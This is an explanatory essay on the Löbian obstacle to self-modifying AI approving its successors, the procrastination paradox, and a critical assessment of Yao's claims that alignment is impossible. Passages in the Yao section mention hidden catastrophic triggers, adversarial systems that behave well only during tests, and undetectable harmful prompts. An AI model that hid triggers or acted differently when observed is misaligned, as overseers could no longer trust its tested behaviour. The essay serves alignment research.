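An AI system might one day rewrite its own program or build a more capable successor. Designers who want it to stay safe could require it to prove that a successor will be safe before building it. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), showed that the simplest version of this plan fails, because an agent that acts only on proofs cannot approve a successor that acts on proofs from the same axioms. They called this the Löbian obstacle. Theorists have since changed its assumptions, restated it in other frameworks, asked whether people face it too, and tried several ways around it.

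### The obstacle

Suppose an agent relies on a theory T, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. It takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. It now considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. The agent can read the successor's program, so it can prove this:

*If the successor takes an action, then T proves that the action is safe.*

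To approve the successor, it needs something stronger:

*If the successor takes an action, then the action is safe.*

The missing step is that whatever T proves is true, a property logicians call the soundness of T. The designers assumed soundness when they judged the first agent safe. But the agent can use only what T proves, and T does not prove its own soundness.

This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory that includes ordinary arithmetic proves its own consistency. Soundness includes the case "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 is not 1, this amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which means T is consistent.

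The agent might instead assume soundness only for statements of the form "this action is safe". Löb's theorem, on which the Troll Bridge argument relies, rules that out too: if T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T already proves S. The proof uses a self-referring sentence of the kind found in diagonal arguments. Let L be "if T proves L, then S".

1. Suppose T proves L. Checking a proof is a mechanical calculation, so T also proves that it proves L. From these two results T proves S.
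2. By assumption, if T proves S, then S. So if T proves L, then S.
3. That last statement is L itself, and all the steps so far can take place within T. So T proves L.
4. By step 2, T also proves S.

The agent can therefore trust the successor's proof that an action is safe only if it could already prove that itself. This defeats the purpose of building a cleverer successor, whose actions the agent can't foresee. The obstacle applies only to proofs the agent hasn't seen. If the successor hands over a written proof, the agent can check it line by line and use the result.

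### An agent with a safe default

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) works out the obstacle for an agent that has a default action for every observation, such as doing nothing. A clever but not fully trusted component, called the suggester, may propose a different action, but it must supply a proof in T that the proposal has at least as much expected utility as the default. The agent checks the proof and follows the proposal if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it takes the default. If T is sound, the agent never does worse on average than its default.

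Now the suggester proposes replacing the agent with a new one of the same design. To justify this, it has to prove three things:

- The replacement works, so the value of the proposal is the average value of what the new agent will do, over everything it might observe next.
- If the new agent only ever took its own default actions, the result would be at least as good as the old default.
- The new agent does at least as well as its own default.

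The first two are facts about the environment, which Fallenstein and Soares take as given. The third depends on how the new agent works. If its suggester fails, the agent takes its default and does exactly as well as the default. If its suggester succeeds, there is a proof in T that the chosen action is at least as good. To conclude that the action *is* at least as good, we need T to be sound.

A theory that extends ZFC and has its own soundness as an axiom is inconsistent by Gödel's theorem. By Löb's theorem, it also proves that the new default is the worst of all possible policies. With plain ZFC, the third proof fails, and the agent can't justify rewrites that are obviously safe.

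The same problem affects the Gödel machine, a self-improving design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, which carries on unchanged unless it can prove that a change is better. The machine can't rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. If it is, the machine might carry on and later accept a faulty proof of any proposal, including, by luck, the best one. So it can't prove that a change would be strictly better than carrying on.

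### Changing the theory

The derivation assumes that the successor uses the same theory, an assumption Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered dropping. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the axioms that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the theory is T₀ and the series ends. The designers could start at T₁₀₀₀, but the number of rewrites would still be fixed in advance, and every successor would have a weaker theory than its predecessor.

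Fallenstein found an infinite series of sound theories that runs the other way, with each theory proving that the *next* one is right about statements that a finite calculation would refute if they were false. "For every n, the AI does not destroy the world in its first n steps" is such a statement if the environment is computable, because if it were false, a calculation would reach the step where it fails. "The AI will eventually press the button" is not, because no finite wait would refute it.

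Comparisons of expected utility fit the class if later rewards count for less. Suppose each day's reward is between 0 and 1 and counts half as much as the previous day's. After eleven days, all remaining rewards together add less than 0.001. If one plan is worse than another, a long enough calculation will therefore reveal it. Fallenstein and Soares show that an agent with such a goal can use the series, though they only outline the proof that the agent can then justify replacing itself.

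An agent of this kind can approve an unlimited line of successors. No theory in the series proves its own consistency, so the series is compatible with Gödel's and Löb's theorems. This is good evidence that the ban on unlimited rewrites is an artifact of two requirements: that all generations share one theory, and that trust extend to every kind of statement.

#### Changing what the agent has to prove

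In December 2013 a MIRI workshop discussed a different change, proposed by the mathematician Nik Weaver. His agent acts if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that an action is safe, or proves that PA proves it, or proves that PA proves that PA proves it, and so on. Suppose a second computer, which also uses PA, displays a theorem that implies some action is safe. The agent can prove that the theorem is provable, and therefore that the action's safety is provable, which is enough for it to act under Weaver's rule.

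But if the second computer displays theorems under the same relaxed rule, the agent knows only that *some* number of layers separates the display from a proof, and it still can't act. It can act if the computer also displays the number.

Fallenstein told a story to explain why the agent may be right to insist on the number. A mathematician believes a theorem because her thesis adviser does, and she has checked that her adviser accepts only what is proven. The adviser believes it because his own adviser does, and so on through an infinite past. Everyone has checked their own adviser in this way, yet nobody has ever proved the theorem. If each person must also pass on a number higher than the one they received, a number such as 1,585 guarantees that someone at most 1,585 steps back had a proof. The number gets smaller at each step back, while the theory stays the same.

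Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, returned to a related idea, which he traces to a comment made 13 years earlier. The agent proves that its successor will *have* safety proofs, rather than directly proving that it will be safe. The agent can do this by examining the successor's program, without assuming that T is sound. The designers, who do believe that T is sound, can then infer safety from the proofs themselves.

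### Other frameworks

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, moved the obstacle from proof to knowledge and belief. Write □S for "T proves S". The proof of Löb's theorem then needs only four conditions:

- There is a sentence that refers to itself in the way L does.
- From □(A → B) and □A, one can infer □B.
- □A implies □□A.
- If A is a theorem, so is □A.

□ doesn't have to mean proof in any of them. If it means "the agent knows" or "the agent believes", it still satisfies the last three in the logics philosophers and game theorists use most. These logics also assume that knowledge is true or that beliefs are consistent. If they are extended with a sentence like L, the agent knows every statement or, in the logics of belief, believes a contradiction. Ahrenbach proposes two weaker logics that avoid this.

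The result shows that formal proofs in a theory such as ZFC are not essential to the barrier. It adds little more as a second derivation, because the new framework meets all four conditions and the argument was almost certain to succeed. Defenders of the standard logics can also object that their languages contain no sentence like L. Ahrenbach answers that these defenders already use self-reference to define common knowledge, as in "A, and everybody knows this sentence". But logicians add common knowledge to these systems without contradiction. The trouble comes from sentences such as L, where "knows" appears in the "if" part. People can form those sentences in English, so his demand that a logic for humanlike agents handle them is still reasonable.

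#### Probabilities instead of proofs

The second condition can fail when beliefs are probabilistic. Suppose "believes" means "assigns a probability of at least 90%". An agent may assign 90% to A and 90% to "if A, then B" but only 80% to B. Löb's proof infers belief in B from the other two beliefs, so it fails for this agent. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning, though he did not show that such agents would approve their successors.

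Also in 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz constructed a system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. If a statement's probability lies strictly between two values, the system assigns probability 1 to that fact. It can't do the same for the exact figure, and this imprecision keeps it consistent. For example, it gives "my probability for this sentence is below 50%" a probability of exactly 50%, but leaves open which side of 50% the true figure lies on. The system avoids the original obstacle, but no computer could run it, and a related difficulty appears when an agent uses it to make decisions.

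Logical induction, the method behind one of the Troll Bridge agents, is computable. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced it in 2016 and designed it so that no simple betting strategy can exploit its probabilities without limit. It also has a kind of self-trust. Roughly, if the system learns that it will later assign a statement a probability of at least 80%, it assigns about 80% or more now. The obstacle is a different problem, because here the later reasoner is the same process with more time to think, and nobody has to decide whether to build it. Trusting later beliefs is also not the same as trusting later actions. According to Demski and colleagues, logical induction does not support a suitable version of the decision theory they favour, and an earlier attempt to combine the two produced no theorem about successors.

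#### Limited resources and cooperation

The obstacle probably remains for real computers, at least for agents that still insist on proof. Gödel's and Löb's theorems put no limit on the length of a proof, but Andrew Critch has proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed.

Critch applied his theorem to a different problem, the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each of two players gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. Let S be "both cooperate". If S is provable, each program finds the proof it needs and cooperates, so S is true. Löb's theorem, which stops an agent from trusting its successor, here implies that S is provable, so both programs cooperate.

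In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb’s Theorem*, Critch replaced Löb's theorem with a lemma by James Payor, which makes the proofs of cooperation in groups about three times as efficient. Suppose T proves that x follows from the provability of "if x is provable, then x". Payor's lemma states that T then proves x:

1. If x is provable, so is the weaker statement "if x is provable, then x".
2. By assumption, x follows from this. So we have proved "if x is provable, then x".
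3. Since we have proved that statement, it is provable, and by assumption x follows.

This proof doesn't need a sentence like L or the third of Ahrenbach's conditions. The obstacle remains, though, because Löb's theorem still holds for T, and a shorter proof of cooperation doesn't help an agent that wants to rely on T's soundness.

### The dispute over real systems

People change how they think without running into Löb's theorem. A participant in an online debate about the obstacle gave the example of someone who resolves to apply Bayes' rule explicitly in certain situations and convinces himself that this is an improvement. He also imagined a forecaster who upgrades her weather software. If she and her computer count as one system, that system has improved itself without meeting the obstacle. He asked why future AI systems should be different.

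Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student working on machine learning, raised a similar objection in an exchange with Fallenstein. He found the case for studying Löb's theorem very abstract. He had seen no concrete example of the difficulty, and the examples he knew from program verification seemed to be evidence against it. He suggested that an AI could restrict itself to changes that are easy to check. For example, it might sort the possible states of the world into finitely many groups, list every conceivable transition between groups, and search the resulting small diagram for problems.

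Fallenstein agreed that ordinary human reasoning doesn't run into the obstacle, but doubted that it is reliable enough. Suppose a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain made billions of changes to itself, each with a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting his values. His values would have a 99.9% chance of surviving a thousand changes, a 37% chance of surviving a million, and almost no chance of surviving a billion. Proofs don't accumulate errors like this, because everything that follows from true axioms is true. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, gives the same reason for using something like proof. He restricts its use to certain changes inside a computer chip, because he thinks formal logic describes most of the outside world poorly.

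Fallenstein also rejected the comparison with program verification, because the first AI in a long line can't examine the millionth in detail when a much cleverer system will design it. It needs a general argument that each generation builds only safe successors, and that argument relies on soundness. The obstacle therefore differs from the claims about undecidability that verified software refutes. Steinhardt's proposal still has some force, because if each agent checks only that the next one acts on proofs and passes on the same rule, as in Payor's approach, the first AI may not have to reason about the millionth.

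Another critic doubted that the model was relevant, because there might be ten billion equally plausible ways to model a self-improving AI, and said one could as well use the Chinese economy. Yudkowsky replied that a precise model, even a wrong one, lets people state exactly what it fails to do. He also argued that someone who couldn't describe a perfect chess program even with unlimited computing power would have no hope of writing a practical one.

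The comparison with chess supports working on idealised problems in general, but it is weaker support for working on this one. Perfect chess is easy with unlimited computing power, so failing to describe how to play it would reveal confusion. Here the ideal is complete certainty about a successor, and requiring that certainty helps create the difficulty. An agent that accepts high probability may not face that difficulty.

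Software that checks mathematical proofs offers a real analogue. In 2006 John Harrison used the proof checker HOL Light to verify a model of its own logical core. HOL Light couldn't prove its own consistency outright, so Harrison verified a version without the axiom of infinity, and then verified the full version using an extra axiom. In both cases a stronger theory was used to verify a weaker one, as with T₇ and T₆. The limit causes little trouble there because mathematicians have other reasons to trust HOL Light, and they decide whether to use it.

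So the obstacle affects systems that must rely on proof alone, but not people, who rely on experience and judgement. The human case is weak evidence about a future AI that makes vast numbers of changes without supervision. But it suggests that some reasoners can sensibly improve themselves without first overcoming the obstacle.

### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares ask outright whether the trouble is one of the "mere artifacts of our use of formal proofs". Their answer is an argument that needs no proof system. An agent has the goal that a certain button be pressed, and doesn't care when. Each day it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its program stays the same and it faces the same choice the next day. It reasons as follows:

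1. Suppose I do nothing today.
2. Tomorrow I will either press the button or have a good argument that I will press it later.
3. In both cases I will press the button in the end, so I can leave it for today.

The agent reasons the same way the next day and every day after, so it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

The agent with a safe default can also end up never pressing the button. Suppose its default is to press, which has a utility of 1, and waiting has the utility of whatever the agent does the next day. If T includes an axiom stating its own soundness, the derivation about replacements also proves that waiting is at least as good as pressing. The agent accepts this proof every day, so it always waits. With plain ZFC, the agent can't complete the proof, so it takes its default and presses the button.

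In this case the obstacle protects the agent from a terrible decision. Any way around it must therefore let the agent trust its successor enough to approve safe rewrites, but not so much that it can put off its task for ever. Two attempts had already failed this test. Yudkowsky derived the paradox for one way of avoiding the obstacle, and Fallenstein derived it in almost the same form for the probabilistic system of Christiano and colleagues. Fallenstein's result is the stronger evidence that the difficulty goes beyond formal proof, because that system was meant to avoid the obstacle by replacing proofs with probabilities.

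But the paradox also assumes an endless future and no penalty for delay. If the agent must press the button by day 100, waiting on that day achieves nothing, so the agent presses, and trusting its later self on earlier days does no harm. If each day's delay instead reduces the value of pressing by 1%, waiting is worth at most 99% as much as pressing today, and no sound argument can show that the two are equally good. A designer can therefore remove the simplest version of the paradox by adding a deadline or a discount, but for an open-ended task this means changing the goal.

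In a discussion of another proposed escape, *Tiling Agents*, a commenter asked when an agent that proves an action leads to its goal will actually achieve that goal. For Payor's approach, the answer probably depends on the kind of goal. If the goal is to avoid harm, any harm would have to happen at some definite step, through an agent that had proved its action safe, and a sound theory rules that out. With a goal such as "press the button eventually", each agent might pass the task on to the next, and the button might never be pressed.

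### Rogers's claim that the obstacle dissolves

In a 2021 online post, Rogers argued that the obstacle disappears once we distinguish a logic from its interpretation. An agent that acts on its proofs in a logic L already assumes that L, suitably interpreted, is true of the world. This assumption lies outside L, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it. The assumption also covers every proof in L, no matter who finds the proof, so the agent can leave the proving to a faster agent and rely on the results.

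A commenter asked what such an agent would do differently. If the assumption affects which conclusions the agent accepts, the agent in effect uses a stronger logic L′, which is L plus the claim that L is sound. It can trust agents that use L, but a successor just like itself uses L′, which it has no grounds to trust. If the assumption affects nothing, the agent is the one that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described, and their proof applies to it. Rogers replied that the theorems were correct but didn't matter, because the successor's beliefs about its logic are irrelevant as long as it acts only on proofs in L.

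Rogers is right about delegating proofs, since designers can program an agent to accept any theorem that a reliable checker has proved in L. This is one step in the descending series of theories. The difficulty returns when the successor has to approve its own successor, because that approval relies on the added rule and not on a proof in L. The designers could extend the rule to all generations by letting each agent approve any successor that follows the same rule. But that rule also seems to let each agent leave pressing the button to the next one. Rogers's distinction explains why people can trust a logic that doesn't prove its own soundness, but it doesn't supply an agent that avoids both the obstacle and the paradox.

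### Successors without proofs

A property of an agent "tiles" if the agent does not want to change it, so that it repeats from one generation to the next. Demski and colleagues looked for tiling properties in agents that maximise expected utility and need no proofs. Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before its latest observation.

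One version, UDT 1.1, chooses a policy for all observations at once. If only outward behaviour affects utility, any policy that includes a self-modification has an equally good counterpart that produces the same behaviour without one, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof takes a few lines, but Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying. An agent that settles all its later choices in advance never has to trust a mind it can't predict.

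UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic but can lead to poor coordination. Suppose an agent must press either a red or a green button in each of two rounds. It knows the rules and which round it is in, but doesn't remember its first choice. Green twice pays $10, red twice pays $5, and one of each pays nothing. If the agent thinks it more than two-thirds likely that its other choice is red, it presses red.

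The main theorem is that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action to the best alternative. Besides ruling out such coordination failures, it assumes that each modification changes only one later decision, that the agent knows its own decision rule, and that changing a decision by self-modification is worth no more than making that decision anyway. It also assumes the agent can tell how valuable its best later choice will be without knowing what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and admit that the assumption is rather strong.

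Löb's theorem plays no part here, because the agent doesn't have to prove anything. But its assumption about later choices largely replaces the proof-based agent's assumption of soundness, since both agents take for granted that later reasoning will be correct. The difficulty has moved from logic to what Demski and colleagues call computational uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the results of calculations not yet carried out.

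A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the assumption by allowing the agent to underestimate the value of its later choice by up to ε. Its preference for modifying itself is then also at most ε. Under further conditions, an agent that learns from experience can make the average error tend to zero.

If the proof is right, this is progress towards limited agents, but averages are a weak safeguard. Serious errors in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would still average out to zero, and a single bad self-modification might be irreversible. Demski and colleagues had already pointed out that an agent can't learn how good a permanent change to itself is, because it never sees all the consequences in a finite time.

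Tiling also doesn't guarantee that an agent achieves its goal. Suppose there is a calendar next to the button, so the agent observes something different each day. If the agent decides one day at a time and is certain that it will press the button on some other day, it rates waiting as highly as pressing. It could wait every day without ever wanting to modify itself.

### What each test supports

| Test | Conclusion it supports | Strength |
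| --- | --- | --- |
| Changing the theory | The ban on unlimited rewrites is an artifact for goals whose failure a finite calculation would reveal | Strong, though the proof for complete agents is only an outline |
| Replacing certainty with probability | Löb's theorem depends on beliefs that combine without loss | Strong for the theorem, weak for decisions |
| Deriving the obstacle again | Limited computing power offers no escape to agents that insist on proof | Moderate |
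| Looking at real systems | Reasoners can improve themselves without proof of their own soundness | Strong for people, weak for an AI that makes billions of unsupervised changes |
| Adopting an escape | Too much trust in later reasoning can defeat an open-ended goal, with or without formal proofs | Strong where delay costs nothing |

The obstacle is genuine for designers who require every generation to use the same theory and prove its successor safe. Most designers only want successors that stay safe and do their work. For them the obstacle looks largely like an artifact, but the question of how far an agent should rely on reasoning it can't yet examine still seems real. A good answer would be a theorem about agents with limited computing power. It would cover irreversible changes and show that the agents approve sensible successors and that one of them eventually presses the button instead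 of leaving it to its successor.

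## Reaching a verdict, shown on a recent claim that alignment is impossible

The order of the tests matters because trying a theorem on a tiny example may take an afternoon, while deriving the same difficulty in another framework can take months, and looking for it in trained systems can use up a research budget.

Suppose one test takes a day and settles the matter 20% of the time, and another takes 100 days and settles it 60% of the time. Starting with the short test costs 1 + 0.8 × 100 = 81 days on average, and starting with the long one costs 100 + 0.4 × 1 = 100.4 days. A sensible order is this:

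1. Check the proof. Follow each definition through it, try the theorem on the smallest possible example, and check the direction of every inequality.
2. Write the theorem next to the conclusion that people draw from it, and mark the differences.
3. Decide what result would change your mind, in either direction, before running any further test.
4. Run the cheap tests. List the assumptions, replace exact demands with tolerances, and ask whether the same argument would rule out something that already exists.
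5. Run the costly tests on whatever is left. These are a second derivation, a search in real systems, and a full design built around an escape.
6. Record which assumptions you varied and which you didn't.

The third step matters because almost any result can be explained away afterwards. Someone might write down, for example, "If checking a system stays hard even when the checker may be wrong one time in twenty, I will treat the barrier as genuine." That result would then be much harder to dismiss.

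| What the tests find | Verdict |
| --- | --- |
| The proof contains an error that nobody has repaired | Undecided, since another proof may exist |
| Someone reaches the original goal by changing a feature that the real problem doesn't require | Artifact |
| The difficulty becomes harmless at a tolerance that users accept | Artifact of the exact demand, for those users |
| The difficulty persists without the suspect feature, and real systems show it where the theorem predicts | Genuine, as far as anyone has varied the assumptions |
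| Every known escape costs about as much as the original difficulty | Probably genuine |
| The proof holds, but nobody has varied an assumption that the real problem may not meet | Undecided |

One paper can make several claims, and each needs its own verdict.

### The argument of *The Alignment Trap*

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that nobody can make a highly capable AI safe through machine learning. A policy, in this paper, assigns an output to every input, and a harm function gives each output a number, with zero meaning safe. An output is catastrophic if its number exceeds some critical level. The alignment error ε is the share of inputs on which the policy does any harm at all, so a perfectly safe policy has ε = 0. Yao makes four core assumptions:

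- The system can fit any pattern of yes-or-no answers on *m* chosen inputs, and *m* grows with its capability.
- A system counts as safe only if someone has proved that it causes no catastrophe on any possible input.
- A higher alignment error never means a lower risk of catastrophe.
- Society tolerates less risk from more powerful systems, so the error it tolerates approaches zero.

Yao begins with an informal argument called the Enumeration Paradox. Developers use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules for good behaviour. To teach a rule by examples, they need examples that cover it completely, which would require already knowing the whole rule.

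The same argument would show that no network can learn to recognise cats, since nobody can write down the rules for that either. Yao could answer that a safe AI, unlike a cat recogniser, must never make mistakes. The paradox would then depend on the demand for zero error, and the theorems would have to show why that demand is necessary.

### Whether the tolerated error must fall to zero

Yao takes a rule from risk analysis, F × N^α ≤ k, where F is the frequency of an accident, N is the number of deaths it causes, and α and k are constants. The tolerated frequency falls as the number of deaths rises. If capability grows without limit, so does the possible damage, and the tolerated frequency goes to zero. Yao concludes that the tolerated alignment error must go to zero too.

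The fourth assumption already contains the conclusion, so the theorem adds little. Its proof also requires that damage can grow without limit, but an accident can't kill more than the roughly 8 billion people on Earth. Suppose α is 1 and society accepts an accident that kills ten people once in a thousand years. Then k is 0.01, and society would accept an accident that kills everyone about once in 800 billion years. That risk is tiny but not zero, a difference that would hardly matter if Yao's other theorems held for tiny errors as well as for zero error.

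A more serious gap is that the proof assumes any fixed alignment error carries a fixed chance of catastrophe, however capable the system is. A chatbot that is rude on 1% of inputs and never does anything worse has an alignment error of 1% and no risk of catastrophe. Designers can try to reduce the chance of catastrophe by limiting what a single mistake can do, for instance by requiring a second approval for dangerous actions.

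It is still plausible that serious failures must become rarer as systems become more powerful. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives better reasons for this than the theorem. Small failure rates add up when people use a system constantly, so one failure in ten million uses means 100 failures in a billion. A failure can also spread if the system copies itself, and competition may favour systems that drift from what their designers wanted.

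### Whether safe policies have measure zero

Yao claims that the safe settings of a ReLU network's parameters have measure zero, meaning that they take up no room in the space of all possible settings, as a line takes up no area in a plane. A ReLU network consists of units that replace negative numbers with zero. In this theorem, a network is safe if the boundary where its outputs turn harmful lies at least a distance ε from every allowed input.

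A network with one unit refutes the claim. Let the input *x* lie between 0 and 1, let the output be *w* × max(0, *x*) + *b*, and call outputs above 1 harmful. If *w* and *b* both lie between 0 and 0.4, the output never exceeds 0.8. It could reach 1 only if *x* were at least 1.5, so the boundary is at least 0.5 away from every allowed input. The allowed values of *w* and *b* fill a square of area 0.16.

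The error is in the step that nudges a safe network's parameters to bring the boundary closer. If the distance to the boundary is exactly ε, any such nudge, however small, makes the network unsafe. If the distance is greater than ε, Yao asserts that a nudge can still take it below ε. But the proof assumes that the distance changes continuously, so only nudges above a certain size can do this. All smaller nudges leave the network safe, so it sits inside a region of safe networks.

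Demanding an exact output does sometimes produce a set of measure zero. If the output at *x* = 1 must be exactly 0.5, then *w* + *b* = 0.5, which is a line with no area. If any output from 0.49 to 0.51 is acceptable, the line widens into a strip, which has positive area. In such cases, measure zero is an artifact of demanding one exact value.

Yao then calculates that a network with a million parameters would need about 2^1,000,000 random samples to give a real chance of finding a safe setting. But training doesn't draw networks at random. It changes the parameters step by step in whatever direction reduces the errors. This is how training routinely fits collections of 1,000 pictures of cats and dogs, even though the chance of labelling them all correctly by tossing a coin is about 1 in 10^301.

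A separate theorem does deal with training, and concludes that the path of the parameters will almost surely never meet the safe set. But it takes as axioms that the safe set is thin and that training paths miss thin sets. Even if both axioms are true, getting close to the safe set may be good enough. Suppose the target is the point (0, 0), and training starts at (1, 1) and halves both coordinates at each step. The parameters never reach the target, but after ten steps they are about 0.001 away.

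Yao's own experiment also counts against the measure-zero claim. Of 50,000 linear policies drawn at random, about 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. Random draws would essentially never hit a set of measure zero.

Yao presents the paper's five lines of argument as independent, but the statistical one uses the measure-zero result as a premise, so it can't support that result. Another line would matter much more if it held. Yao claims that at high levels of capability, making a system more capable generally makes it less safe. Training would then lead away from safe policies, however many there were. The paper supports this claim only with an informal sketch, in which learning broad patterns gradually removes the sharp exceptions that safety requires.

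### Whether verification becomes intractable

Yao's result on verification has the soundest proof. It turns a logical formula with *m* variables into a policy that gives a safe output when the formula is true and an unsafe one when it is false. The policy is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is true for all 2^*m* combinations of values. Deciding this is coNP-complete, so a fast method for it would give one for every problem in coNP. Hardly anyone expects such a method to exist, so there is probably no fast way to verify every policy. The difficulty was already known. Großmann cites a 2017 result by Guy Katz and colleagues that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete.

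As with the halting problem, the result concerns a method that must handle every case, and it leaves open how many trained networks are hard to check. It also depends on the size of the tolerated error. Yao concedes that the proof works only if ε is smaller than the smallest error a faulty policy can have, which is 2^−*m*. Yao nevertheless argues that high-stakes uses require an error of at most one in a billion, and that this falls "squarely within this intractable region" for any sufficiently complex system. The numbers point the other way:

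| Variables *m* | Possible inputs | Threshold 2^−*m* | Does the theorem cover an error of 10^−9? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | About 1 million | About 10^−6 | Yes |
| 29 | About 537 million | About 1.9 × 10^−9 | Yes |
| 100 | About 1.3 × 10^30 | About 8 × 10^−31 | No |

The theorem covers an error of one in a billion only when the policy has fewer than a billion inputs, which is few enough for a computer to try them all.

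Random testing can help with the larger systems. If a policy errs on more than one input in a billion, 3 billion random inputs will reveal a failure about 95% of the time. At 1,000 decisions a second, the speed in Yao's example, that takes about 35 days, whatever *m* is. The test may also reject a policy that is only slightly better than the limit, but most engineers could accept that.

#### The defence of ε-robustness

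Yao anticipates the objection that the results depend on requiring perfect safety, and answers it with an "ε-Bound Inheritance Theorem", according to which, under certain conditions, if the perfectly safe policies have measure zero, then so do the policies that are safe to within any tolerance ε. This can't hold for every tolerance, because at a tolerance of 100% every policy qualifies, and the set of all policies does not have measure zero.

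The proof picks a tolerance δ stricter than ε and treats every policy that meets ε as one that also meets δ. This is wrong, because a policy can meet the looser tolerance and fail the stricter one. The theorem also requires that the original argument never use the value zero. Such an argument would already cover every tolerance, so the theorem would add nothing to it.

The definition of "ε-robust safety" has a related flaw. It requires a safe output on every input and on all inputs within distance ε of it. The first requirement already covers those nearby inputs, so the definition is equivalent to perfect safety whatever the value of ε.

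Yao makes a better argument in a later section on why the worst case matters. Random tests don't find the rare input that an adversary is searching for, and the adversary may be a capable system with the wrong goal. Such a system might also behave well only during tests, or change its surroundings so that later inputs differ from the tested ones. These are good reasons to look beyond averages, but they don't show that trained networks are as hard to check as the worst formulas, particularly if designers choose networks that are easy to check.

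Another theorem in the paper concerns hidden triggers. Yao imagines a policy that causes a catastrophe whenever a function with a secret key outputs 1, and argues that finding an input that sets it off is as hard as breaking a cipher. But the function outputs 1 on about half of all inputs, so the chance that 20 random inputs all fail to set it off is about one in a million. A trigger that responded to a single secret input would be far harder to find. According to Großmann, Sarah Ball and colleagues proved in 2026 that there can be language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. So the worry seems well founded, although Yao's proof fails.

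#### The record and a published response

| Claim | Assumptions varied | Verdict | Not varied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The tolerated error falls to zero | Unlimited damage; every harm counted as error | Zero is an artifact, but serious failures must still be very rare | How the risk from one error grows with capability |
| Safe policies have measure zero | Exact outputs; random drawing | False as stated; whether training finds safe policies is undecided | Whether training for capability works against safety |
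| Verification is intractable | Size of the tolerated error; exact answers | Genuine for a fast checker of all policies; undecided for trained networks | How often trained networks contain hard cases or hidden triggers |

These verdicts apply to the June 2025 version. Yao acknowledges that language models helped develop the proofs and mentions an unfinished effort to verify the main theorems in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. A completed check should expose a reversed inclusion.

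Großmann takes up only the verification result and describes it more modestly, as showing that checking a strict safety requirement is coNP-complete in some settings. Großmann adds that such results make a general procedure for certifying alignment unlikely, but don't imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. Großmann still concludes that alignment is "not solvable", meaning that nobody can guarantee it under open-ended conditions. Großmann also discusses a counter-proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, which combines a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier, but objects that its guarantee would be only as good as the world model.

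Yao's conclusions are less absolute than the title and abstract suggest. Yao calls alignment "a fundamental logical contradiction" in the abstract, but in the discussion describes the results as constraints and "not a declaration of impossibility". Under these constraints, developers can still limit capability until verification is feasible, accept a risk that nobody has proved to be small, or look for systems that are safe by construction.

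### The claim that no computational escape exists

In *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (September 2025), Yao considers types of network that, when large enough, can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. Yao claims that every useful network of this kind has catastrophic failures throughout its input space, with "no computational escape routes".

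In the central step, Yao confuses what a network can do with what it must do. A type of network that can approximate every function can also approximate the safe ones. To get from "can" to "must", Yao argues that nearly all smooth functions are full of catastrophes, so a large network chosen at random almost certainly has them. This argument again relies on random drawing, but Yao grants that training favours stable regions and that a random input is unlikely to trigger a failure.

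"Catastrophe" also changes meaning. In the mathematics Yao draws on, it means a point where a function folds or turns. The function x² has such a point at zero, where its output changes more slowly than anywhere else. Hassler Whitney proved in 1955 that, for typical smooth maps from one plane to another, these points lie along curves, so they don't fill the plane. For ReLU networks, Yao counts inputs close to a kink, where the slope changes. The output doesn't jump at a kink, and crossing one need not harm anybody.

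For two-dimensional inputs, Yao calculates that a network is safe only up to a size of about 0.00003, which rules out even one neuron. But one ReLU neuron easily meets the calculation's requirement that at most 1% of inputs lie within 0.001 of a kink. Its only kink lies along a straight line, and in a disc of radius 1, at most about 0.13% of the area is that close to the line.

The paper's best evidence is that adversarial examples, inputs altered imperceptibly so that a network misclassifies them, are easy to find for real systems. Yao infers that real tasks force networks to be this sensitive. However, an imperceptible change to a photograph doesn't change what it shows, so a correct classifier would give the same answer. The examples show that networks have learned something other than the task, but not whether better training could prevent this.

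Yao argues that anything able to detect these failures must be a universal approximator and is therefore unreliable. This is meant to rule out debate, interpretability research and automated verification. But a verifier doesn't have to be a neural network or work on every network. Yao also applies the argument to any system that might find a loophole in the paper. If every objector is unreliable by definition, no result could count against the claim, so nobody could carry out the third step of the procedure.

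This leaves Yao's milder claim that a trained network will always have some inputs on which it behaves unpredictably. The claim is plausible for present networks but undecided for networks designed to be stable over a limited range of inputs.

### Errors of judgment

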